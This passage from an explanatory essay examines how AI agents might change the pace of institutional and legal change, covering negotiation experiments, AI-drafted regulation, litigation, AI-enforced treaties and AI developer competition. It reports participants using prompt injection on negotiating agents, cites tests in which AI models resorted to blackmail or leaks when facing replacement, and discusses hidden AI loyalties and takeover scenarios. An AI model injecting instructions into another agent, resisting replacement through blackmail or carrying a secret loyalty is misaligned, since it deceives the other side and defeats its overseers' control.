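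They expect some better market designs to become practical too. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure that can match workers with employers. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until there are no more applications. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. The procedure needs long lists of preferences, which are tedious for people to write, but an agent could infer them from a conversation.

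But easier communication also causes congestion. If an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers receive far too many and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Firms may also make their prices deliberately confusing to defeat agents that compare them. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

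Their most interesting prediction for institutions is that platforms will make some actions harder again. A social network might charge for each post, so that a post once again shows that its author cares. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages. A city council that received a million petitions a week would have the same reason to charge for petitions. Some of the effort it takes to propose a change helps officials tell which proposals people really want, so officials may try to preserve that effort.

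Agents also need to know what people want, which is easier for some decisions than others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. Choosing a constitution is presumably more like buying a house, because an agent would have to learn many preferences.

### Tests of negotiating agents

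The clearest case of AI reopening agreements comes from business. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart started using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly have handled one by one. This is what the skeptical case predicts, since the contracts had stayed as they were partly because nobody had time to revisit them.

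For their own study, they recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated against every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less of the value when they did, while dominant agents claimed more. The lease and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Warm agents created more value in these negotiations, mainly because they failed to reach a deal less often.

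The researchers also found that some participants succeeded with prompt injection, which means inserting text into the conversation that the other side's agent follows as an instruction. A deal reached this way takes little effort to make, but the other side has hardly agreed to it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 the company gave each employee $100 and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled without checking back with them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees later exchanged the goods in person.

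Anthropic ran three more versions of the market that did not count. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. People with the stronger model made about two more deals on average. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But people rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

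The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and none of them had much at stake. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that easier bargaining will lead people to reopen bad agreements, because they would first have to notice that the agreements are bad.

Language models are also not always the best negotiators. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), researchers at the Tecnológico de Monterrey and the company Freight Technologies tested nine language models against two specialised negotiating programs in a tournament modelled on freight brokering, where shippers and carriers haggle over price. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models. Results also depended heavily on whether carriers or shippers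 were scarce. An agent trained by trial and error beat all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62 percent to 16 percent.

Most of these tests involve two parties at a time, but laws affect thousands or millions of people. Imas and Krishnan, who write about the economics of AI, varied the number of agents. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. With barter alone, two agents traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded, possibly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, 12 form 66, and the 10,000 residents in one of Krier's examples would form about 50 million.

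The researchers then tried several remedies. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs did not help much, and they never started using the IOUs as money, even though they could explain in conversation why this would make sense. Finally, the researchers set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common currency, and every trade succeeded.

The experiment suggests that easy communication does not replace institutions. Agents that could talk freely within the rules still needed somebody to give them money and a market. But the experiment was small and very simple, and stronger agents might manage better. If real agents come to depend on a common exchange, that exchange could become very hard to replace, since anyone who left it would have nobody to trade with.

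The experiments closest to lawmaking are about deliberation. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on contested political questions. The system drafted a statement meant to appeal to the whole group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. So AI can apparently help people find words they agree on. However, the groups had no power to change a law, and their members gave up nothing by agreeing.

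### Governments that draft rules with AI

Governments have begun to use AI to write and review rules, but most of the evidence so far is about plans. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a first draft. Complex rules can otherwise take months or years. According to meeting notes, Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

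The results were much more modest. ProPublica learned of only one rule that the department had drafted with AI, a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff, the presenter had Gemini write a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

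The 30-day target also covers only part of the process. Suppose a rule takes two years, with six months for drafting and eighteen for review, public comment and lawsuits. If AI cuts the drafting to one month, the rule still takes nineteen months, and the department can change rules only about a quarter faster. Some of that gain may just offset the department's loss of more than 100 attorneys since Donald Trump returned to office.

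A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a July 2025 Washington Post report that ProPublica cites. Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in the same year, and the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help it write and amend laws. These examples show that governments want to change rules faster, but they don't show that any rules have changed.

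### Cheaper lawsuits

Courts can also change rules without the consent of everyone who benefits from the old ones, which makes litigation a more promising route for the skeptical case than negotiated reform. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI could speed up the common law, which judges develop case by case. He cites studies in which AI made people 12 to 32 percent faster at legal tasks and raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 percent.

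Thompson expects cheaper legal work to lead to fewer disputes, because lawyers will write more complete contracts that settle in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong. But Thompson also expects a larger share of the disputes that do arise to go to trial.

He explains the increase in trials with an example in which Quincy buys a used van from Genevieve and it breaks down. Quincy sues for $10,000. He thinks he has a 60 percent chance of winning, and she thinks he has a 50 percent chance. If a trial costs each of them $2,000, he will accept any settlement above $4,000 and she will pay up to $7,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $200 each, he will accept no less than $5,800 and she will pay no more than $5,200, so they go to court.

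Every trial gives judges another chance to revise a precedent. *AI and the law* (2024) makes the same argument and adds that the law changes faster when people challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. Thompson is most confident in his prediction for tort law, which covers accidents and other harms between people who usually have no contract. Better contracts cannot reduce the number of these disputes, so cheaper lawsuits should mean more trials. For property and contract law, he thinks the effect could go either way.

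Court procedure might also change. The legal scholar Abramowicz (2026) points out that policies on arbitration, class actions and plea bargaining depend on the cost of legal services. Class actions, for example, let many people combine claims too small to pursue alone. If anyone could sue cheaply over $50, one of the main reasons for class actions would disappear.

Legal outcomes may not become cheaper, though. An essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology identifies three obstacles: regulation, the adversarial nature of legal disputes and the need for human involvement. Many places prohibit non-lawyers from doing legal work, which may limit what consumers can do with AI. If both sides can afford ten times as many arguments, they may end up spending as much as before, and a judge still has to read everything.

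### Cheaper obstruction

The main objection to the skeptical case is that AI makes it easier to block changes as well as to propose them. A homeowner who would never have written a ten-page objection to a new apartment building can have an AI agent write one overnight, and then an appeal if it fails.

Courts are especially exposed to a rise in cases, because most people with a valid legal claim never pursue it. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, attributes this to barriers to using the courts, and warns that AI tools could improve access to justice while making its delivery worse. If people now bring one in ten of their claims and AI raises this to two in ten, the courts have twice as many cases without any increase in wrongdoing.

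Hammond imagined how this might play out in a 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, the last in his series to cover the default path. In his scenario, AI lobbyists and robocallers that imitate local accents flood congressional offices around 2030. A few years later, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and some regulators suffer something like a denial-of-service attack, in which the volume of requests stops a system from working. Countries with high trust and ministerial government carry out sweeping civil service reforms. In the United States, judicial review, the Senate filibuster and union protests stall similar reforms.

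This is informed speculation, not data, as Hammond says. But it is plausible that obstruction will often have the advantage, because a new rule usually has to get through several stages and its opponents only need to stop it at one. If a proposal has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of five stages, it has about a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If AI-assisted opponents reduce the chance at each stage to 60 percent, its overall chance falls to about 8 percent.

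Officials can use AI to defend themselves against mass submissions. Federal agencies already use it to sort public comments, and a regulator could have it group a million near-identical objections into a few dozen arguments. Courts could raise filing fees or tighten the rules on who may sue, and Thompson thinks such steps might prevent the law from speeding up at all. Higher fees and tighter rules would protect courts from overload, but they would also bring back some of the expense and difficulty that AI had removed, so they would not necessarily help people who want to change the law.

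If obstruction wins, existing rules would last longer without anyone setting out to entrench them, but they might matter less. In Hammond's scenario, overloaded courts push civil and commercial disputes into private arbitration, where AI judges reach decisions in an afternoon, and patients tired of waiting for drug approvals turn to grey markets. The courts and the drug regulator would still exist, so a count of replaced institutions would show no change, even though people were increasingly living under other rules.

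### Whether effort was the main obstacle

For some rules, the work of drafting and discussion was never the main obstacle. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election, is a single sentence. Congress proposed it in 1789, but the states didn't finish ratifying it until 1992, and a drafting tool could not have shortened that delay by much.

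But the amendment's history also offers the skeptics some support. The amendment had been largely forgotten until 1982, when a Texas student named Gregory Watson began writing to state legislatures to ask them to ratify it. Persuading enough of them took ten years. The votes were apparently available, but nobody had been willing to do the tedious work of asking for them. An AI agent could have written all the letters in an afternoon. However, few legislators had a strong reason to oppose this amendment, and if it had been more controversial, its opponents could have written letters too.

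A veto can arise in two situations. In one, the people who can block a change would accept some version of it, but nobody has found that version. AI could help a great deal here by searching thousands of packages for one that every side would accept. The lease and job negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament had this structure, since each side could give way on what it cared about least.

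In other cases, the people who can veto a reform lose under every version of it. A senator from a small state will not find a package that makes up for losing equal representation in the Senate, and a president does not want to negotiate a shorter term. Easier bargaining helps only if the winners can compensate the veto holders enough to get their agreement, and those who hold power afterwards may be unable to promise credibly that the compensation will continue.

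Some rules also require delays and supermajorities to change, so that a temporary majority cannot rewrite them. If AI made these requirements easy to meet, people who value stability could respond by raising them. For example, a legislature that went from receiving one serious proposal for a constitutional amendment each year to receiving a thousand might well require two votes several years apart.

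Finally, people have to accept the result. Anthropic's employees were happy to let agents trade for them without asking for approval, but they were trading things like ping-pong balls. Someone whose agent buys a second snowboard can sell one. They would probably want to be consulted before their agent traded away their right to a jury trial. A rule that millions of people must read, think about and approve themselves cannot change much faster than they can do so.

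## Agreements that AI could make binding

People sometimes turn down a reform that would make them all better off, even when bargaining takes no time, effort or money, because they don't expect one another to keep the deal. Economists call this a commitment problem. An AI system that could enforce promises might solve this problem and let such reforms go ahead. It could also let people make rules that nobody can change later.

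### Why rulers block reforms that would pay for everyone

The economist Daron Acemoglu described the political version of the problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). If Coase's reasoning worked in politics, a ruler who stood to lose from an efficient reform would accept a payment for allowing it, and wasteful policies would be rare. Acemoglu argues that they are common because no higher authority can enforce a deal with the ruler in the way that the state enforces private deals.

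Suppose a ruler has a monopoly on foreign trade. Trade earns 100 a year. The ruler takes 40 and the merchants get 60. If the merchants could trade freely, they would spend 20 a year on ships and earn 150, or 130 after costs. They offer the ruler 60 a year, which would leave them 70, so both sides would gain. The ruler could step down and live on the 60 as a pension, or stay in power and promise to take no more than 60 in tax.

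| Outcome (per year) | Ruler | Merchants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly continues | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Ruler steps down, merchants pay | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Ruler steps down, merchants stop paying | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Ruler stays, keeps the promise | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Ruler stays, takes everything | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Once the ruler steps down, the merchants control the courts and the army, and they gain 60 a year by stopping the pension. The ruler foresees this and keeps the monopoly. If the ruler stays in power, the merchants have to build the ships first, and then the ruler gains 70 by seizing the profits. The merchants foresee this and don't build, so the country stays at 100 however good its negotiators are.

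A ruler who stays in power does have some reason to keep the promise, because merchants who lose everything this year won't build ships next year. Seizing the profits brings in an extra 70 once but loses 20 every year afterwards. With these numbers, the ruler keeps the promise only if next year's income is worth at least 78 percent as much to them as this year's. A ruler who sees a one in four chance of losing power each year would seize the profits now. A ruler who has stepped down is in a weaker position than the merchants were, because a former ruler has nothing to withhold if the pension stops.

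Real rulers have had both worries. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give the example of Francis I of Austria, who resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution. Augusto Pinochet left power under a Chilean constitution that entitled him to a lifetime seat in the Senate, with a senator's immunity. In 2000 Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of that immunity. Many people think he deserved it, but a dictator offered a similar arrangement today has reason to doubt that it would be honored.

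In *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014), Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory by varying how far players could bind themselves. More commitment led to better results for the group, even when only some players could make binding promises and even when making them meant giving up power. But players cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. Only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect.

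### Krier's answer

Krier admits that Acemoglu's objection is tricky, since a sovereign can always go back on a deal. He hopes that publicity will help, because once agents put a public price on everything, "it's harder to steal what is clearly priced and publicly recorded." A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party, for example, would have to make a visible offer to everyone who would lose access. He could still bribe an official in secret, but people would know what an honest deal looked like. Krier would also use software to audit public spending, look for signs of corruption and watch for regulators who have started to serve the firms they regulate.

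In the example, the ruler gains 70 by breaking the promise, so publicity prevents this only if the ruler would lose more than 70 from the drop in support. A loss of 30 would not change the ruler's decision, which fits the finding of Galiani and colleagues that small improvements have little effect. Publicity also works only through people who can punish the ruler, such as voters, judges and officers. Krier's audits could make a large difference where these people are strong, but where they are weak, the ruler can ignore the published report and keep the money, or switch the software off.

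Publicity could even make the pension less secure, because voters would see each year how much they were paying a former dictator. Krier's proposal also leaves the state's courts as the last resort for enforcing contracts, so it can't supply an enforcer when the state is the one breaking its promise.

### What an AI enforcer would change

Suppose instead that the ruler and the merchants hand the treasury and the palace guard to an AI system that both sides have inspected. Its instructions are to pay the ruler 60 a year, and neither side can change them alone. The ruler can now afford to step down. As the skeptical case predicts, an old institution that would otherwise have survived disappears.

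Thirty years later, a new trade route halves the merchants' business, and they earn 65 after costs but still owe 60. Under an ordinary pension, they would default or ask the ruler to accept less. Under the AI system, the outcome depends on how the founders wrote its instructions. The founders could have told it to accept any change that both sides sign, which would prevent broken promises but still allow renegotiation.

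But the ruler has a good reason to object to that clause. If the ruler's signature can end the pension, the merchants can threaten the ruler's family until the ruler signs. A pension that nobody can change, even with the ruler's consent, would make the threat pointless. So people who want a strong guarantee may also ask for a ban on amendments, and reasonable people on the other side may agree to it in exchange for the reform.

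Constitutions already contain such bans. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish its federal structure or its protection of human dignity. But it relies on human judges and officials to uphold the ban, and another article refers to the possibility that the German people will adopt a new constitution. If an AI system controlled the treasury and had no instruction to accept a new constitution, people could not escape the ban by adopting one.

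This is why an AI enforcer supports both sides of the dispute. It raises the replacement rate while people make the deals that distrust had blocked, and lowers it once the deals are in place. Krier suggests that agents could put a price on stability, as options markets do for volatility, so that people would buy only as much as they wanted. In the example, however, most of the burden of stability falls on the merchants' children, who had no agent at the negotiation.

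### Treaties between rival states

States have the worst commitment problems, because no court can compel them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that these problems hurt states even when they avoid war, through arms races and lost trade. Commitment is harder when power is shifting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. This year A would win with 70 percent probability, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would do better with a 70-30 split. But B is growing quickly, and next year B would win with 70 percent probability. B could then refuse any settlement that gave it less than 60, which would leave A with 40 at most. A knows this, so it attacks now, while war is still worth 60 to it.

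*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could be the missing enforcer, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. If both countries could hand their weapons to a system that would keep to the 70–30 split next year, A would have no reason to attack. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one.

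In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes an AGI-enforced treaty between two countries. Each country would build its own enforcement system, and both would align all their military and police AIs and robots with the treaty. The agreement could in principle bind them indefinitely. He thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, though they might not want them to last indefinitely.

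Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sketch a more centralised version in their Forethought paper. Groups that disagree about values but are willing to compromise could jointly design an AI system whose goals represent all their interests, then give it enough military power to enforce the compromise. They suggest, explicitly as speculation, that the ability to build AI with chosen goals could solve commitment problems. MacAskill's scheme could fail if one country kept a hidden force outside the treaty, whereas under the joint design nobody would have the power to correct a flaw in the shared system.

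Either way, each side has to verify the loyalty of machines that its rival may have built, which is much harder than verifying existing kinds of arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems and check compliance by tracking chips and their use. Inspectors can count chips, but to verify loyalty they would have to know what a system will do in a crisis that has never happened, and also that the system they examined is the one running in every tank.

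MacAskill relies on future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and says only that verification would be possible in principle. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he also lists undetectable secret loyalties among the dangers of advanced AI. His treaty won't work if builders can hide a loyalty from every inspector.

*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AI systems could inspect each other, jointly train a successor, or keep its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in joint custody. It acknowledges that weights alone don't reveal how a system will behave, that one side could sabotage the successor, and that every method of verification needs verifying. But it argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the treaty better than the alternative. In its example, side A gets 70 from a treaty both sides honour,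 perhaps 20 if side B cheats, and 60 from war now, so A should sign if the chance of cheating is below 20 percent.

That tolerance shrinks quickly as the stakes rise. If cheating would let B destroy A, which A counts as a loss of 500, A should sign only if the chance of cheating is below about 2 percent. A commenter on the post similarly objects that uncertainty about who will win could become intolerable and lead to war before anyone builds a trustworthy enforcer.

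*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a less ambitious proposal. Governments would keep control of their own AI agents, which would obey every order except those that break a designated treaty. This might require less intrusive inspection, which matters because inspectors checking a country's compliance may also learn its military secrets. The article also considers countries that lead in AI and promise to share the benefits with others. The other countries have the same worry as the ruler with the pension, since the leader could stop sharing once it was far ahead. AI agents that refused to help break the promise might make it "nearly irrevocable".

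According to the article, AI could also make treaties less reliable than they are now. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that a state acts only through its agents. Human agents sometimes refuse to break a treaty, or tell a journalist about the breach, or worry that a foreign court will prosecute them. An AI agent that was loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would do none of this. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. It also cites tests in which leading AI models resorted to blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement, often against direct orders. Systems like these would be bad at upholding treaties, and officials who replaced their staff with them would lose some of the restraint that makes promises credible today.

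### The Ethereum fork

People have already tried to make agreements that no human could alter. Ethereum is a network of computers that maintain a shared ledger of a digital currency, ether, and run programs called smart contracts. Each computer checks the others' results, so no single owner can stop or rewrite a contract. In the spring of 2016, investors put around 14 percent of all ether, worth about $150 million, into The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of such a contract. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in English.

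In June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract. It paid out money before it updated the investor's balance, so a withdrawal could trigger another before the contract had recorded the first. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund that nobody could empty for about four weeks. During the delay, developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that transferred the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new version in July. A minority considered the reversal a betrayal and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

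The contract had worked exactly as written. Its users got around it by agreeing to treat a different ledger as the real one. The code was unalterable only as long as enough people chose to run it, and an ordinary constitution similarly depends on enough people choosing to follow it.

But users do not withdraw their consent easily. In 2017 an accident with another contract froze more than 500,000 ether, about half a percent of the total. The ether's owners asked for a similar rescue, and the community refused. The DAO's investors were numerous and held a large share of the currency, while the later victims were few. An agreement that depends on human consent can therefore be hard to undo for anyone who can't assemble a majority.

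AI-run enforcement could avoid this dependence if it no longer needed people to operate it. Finnveden and his coauthors argue that people could not bring down a regime by refusing to cooperate if aligned AI systems did every critical job, including those in energy, manufacturing and the army. Ethereum's users could leave because they owned the computers. They could also take a complete copy of the ledger with them, which people cannot do with a country's territory or tanks.

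The escape would be incomplete, however, until machines did all of the essential work. As long as human engineers keep the power stations running and replace broken chips, they can veto an agreement, much as Ethereum's users overrode The DAO's code. Two governments could sign an AGI-enforced treaty long before machines can do that work, and it would then be binding only as long as the engineers went along with it.

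Most of Ethereum's users thought they were correcting a mistake. A system they couldn't change would have let the attacker keep the money. Unlike simple code, an AI enforcer might have recognised that the investors never meant to allow such withdrawals, and so avoided the problem. But this advantage helps only with mistakes in the wording. If the founders of an institution intended something foolish, an AI system that understands them perfectly will enforce it, and reloading the original copy of the system will produce the same answer.

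### Expiry dates

MacAskill's remedy in *How to Make the Future Better* is "explicitly temporary commitments". Any major new law or institution would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless reauthorised. He recommends this especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with AI rights, ownership of resources in space, and governance of a project to build AGI.

The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. He took the figure from mortality tables, as roughly the time in which half of the adults alive at any moment would die. (It also happens to be the median lifespan of national constitutions since then.)

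MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Those countries got the better deal they expected, since the permanent agreements capped any member's votes at 40 percent, whereas the American company Comsat had previously held a majority.

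An expiry date makes a promise less valuable to the person who relies on it. Suppose the merchants guarantee the ruler's pension for only 20 years, and the ruler discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Sixty a year for 20 years is worth about 750 today, while keeping the monopoly and its 40 a year forever is worth 800, so the ruler refuses. A guarantee of 23 years would be just long enough. An elderly ruler would accept a much shorter one, but a ruler who expected medicine to extend life by centuries would not. Temporary treaties between states have a related weakness, because a country that expects to be weaker when the treaty expires may prefer to fight before then.

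MacAskill also suggests measuring the period in computation instead of years. If AI officials thought a hundred times faster than people, they would do 2,000 years' worth of deliberation in 20 calendar years, so a law could be badly out of date long before it lapsed. A limit on computation would end the law sooner, but it would also give those in power a reason to slow their computers down or to dispute how much computation had been used.

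The more serious problem is that those in power may extend the commitment. Britain's income tax legally expires every year, and Parliament has kept renewing it since 1842. Renewal could be even easier for a government with AI enforcement. MacAskill's own "lock-in escape velocity" is a series of such extensions, each longer than the last. Finnveden and his coauthors add that much of the cost of stability may be fixed, such as the cost of enforcing international agreements centrally. By the time a 20-year treaty ran out, the parties would already have paid for the enforcement system, and keeping it for another thousand years might cost them very little.

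An AI enforcer could also enforce the expiry date. Its designers could instruct it to stop obeying the government on a given day unless the public had voted for renewal, and to ignore any attempt to postpone the vote. This would be a stronger safeguard than today's sunset clauses, which a legislature can usually repeal. Finnveden and his coauthors similarly describe institutions that resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting.

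But the rules for renewal would then have to be permanent, including the rules about who counts as a voter. If AI systems later gained the vote, or a government created millions of loyal new citizens, the enforcer would have to decide whether a renewal vote was still the kind its designers intended.

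## Competition among firms, states and values

The skeptical case's premise about competition is that when an arrangement works worse than a rival's, people copy the rival, or the rival buys it out or conquers it. An AI enforcer binds only the people within its reach, so a country could build a permanent rule into its police and treasury and still lose to a neighbour with a better rule.

AI could strengthen a country's rivals by speeding up growth. If one country's economy grows at 3 percent a year and another's at 2 percent, the first takes 71 years to double in size relative to the second. If AI raised those rates to 30 and 20 percent, the same change would take less than nine years. Governments would have much less time to correct a bad economic policy before a rival overtook them.

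But this works only while there are rivals, and some people expect AI to leave one power in charge of everything.

### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. In the first, one power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the second, competition continues until the values that spread best have crowded out the rest.

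Hanson thinks a takeover would need a sudden leap known as "foom", in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill says slower scenarios could also end in a takeover, but Hanson says MacAskill doesn't show how. An AI system that never dies has no obvious advantage over others that never die. Hanson points out that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time.

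Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. This doesn't help the skeptical case much, since a billion years is a thousand times the threshold Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use for lock-in.

Hanson worries more about MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries debating what makes a good society before it does anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to restrain every nation might come to dominate them all. He thinks many people believe they already know the best values, fear that those values would lose an open contest, and would use the body to protect them.

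An antitrust agency can break up a company, but courts can overrule the agency and a legislature can abolish it. Only its own members could check a world body. If the members kept enough force to defy the body, it might be too weak to restrain them, but if they gave up that force, they could not stop it from becoming the dominant power.

How seriously to take the possibility of a takeover therefore depends partly on whether one AI developer is likely to leap ahead of the others. Some evidence on this question has emerged since Hanson wrote in 2022.

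### Turnover among AI developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

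*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that the lead has "changed hands" 17 times and presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, though it also calls GPT-4 an outlier. But the lead can also pass between two models from the same company. According to the scores in Epoch's table, the top model changed six times between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the end of June 2026, but the top company changed only twice, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November and OpenAI took it back in December. OpenAI's models led on all but 23 days of that period.

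But OpenAI's rivals were often very close. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, compared with 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. Small revisions to the index can also change which company led. In the May edition, Google leads for two additional weeks, in February and March.

Free alternatives are also close behind. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in the years before. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if its score is statistically close to the older closed model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests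 and leading companies don't always release their best systems.

By June 2026 no developer had pulled far ahead of the others, at least in public. So far this looks more like Hanson's competitive world than the start of a takeover. However, the index would not show a large advance inside a company until the company released the model.

The seven-week figure measures how long a model stays first in a ranking, so it also provides little evidence about how long institutions last. OpenAI remained the same company after losing first place to Google for three weeks.

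### Who owns the chips

A downloaded model is not much use without computers to run it on, and a few companies own most of those. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. (The underlying data miss some owners.)

Several of the competing developers rent computing power from these companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. If Anthropic overtook OpenAI, some of the rent would move from Microsoft and Oracle to Google and Amazon, but the five companies would still own most of the chips. Google would profit even though Anthropic's models compete with its own.

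New companies can still enter the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A new company with enough money could rent some of the rest. But the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, and newcomers would then have to outbid them.

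### Personal agents and platforms

AI might also weaken some of the companies that dominate the internet. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia charge fees for matching buyers with sellers. Suppose a hotel charges $200 a night and pays $30 of it to a booking site. If a traveller's AI agent could deal directly with the hotel's agent, they could agree on $185, and the traveller and the hotel would each be $15 better off.

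Agents would also make it easier to switch providers. People often stay with a mediocre tax preparer because they would have to explain their finances again to a new one. An agent could explain them in seconds. Platforms would still be useful for settling disputes, selling insurance and weeding out fake hotels, but more companies could compete to do this work, and fees would probably fall.

For this to happen, the traveller needs an agent that can shop anywhere. A large technology company could instead give agents away and restrict them to businesses on its own platform, much as phone makers control their app stores. In March 2025, Meta started offering free AI agents to businesses with pages on Facebook and Instagram, but only people on those platforms could use them. Such a company could also sell places in its agent's recommendations, and the hotel might pay $30 again.

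The alternative is an open network in which any agent can deal with any other. Companies and governments would have to agree on common standards and ways to catch fraud, which is hard to organise. The early web was also fairly open, yet a few platforms came to dominate online commerce. Agents might therefore replace booking sites but leave hotels and travellers dependent on whoever supplies the agents.

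### Owners who outlast their firms

Even if firms constantly replaced one another, the same people could stay rich. An investor who owns a tenth of every AI company will own a tenth of whichever one wins.

New firms currently create new fortunes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel explain that small firms sometimes grow very fast by taking customers from established ones. Founders and early employees own much of these firms, so some of the wealth goes to newcomers instead of the biggest past investors. Trammell and Patel expect this "wealth churn" to end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because investors will own them.

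Suppose that in each decade the founders and early employees of new firms gain 10 percent of all corporate wealth, and existing owners' shares shrink by a tenth. Families that together owned everything at the start would own only half after about 66 years. Without human founders and early employees, they would still own everything then, however many new firms had replaced old ones.

Ordinary savers would struggle to invest in many firms during their fastest growth, because the firms are still private then and only insiders and large investors can buy shares. The portion of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel think large fortunes could still disappear through war, high taxes or heirs who spend everything, but that AI might make such shocks rarer.

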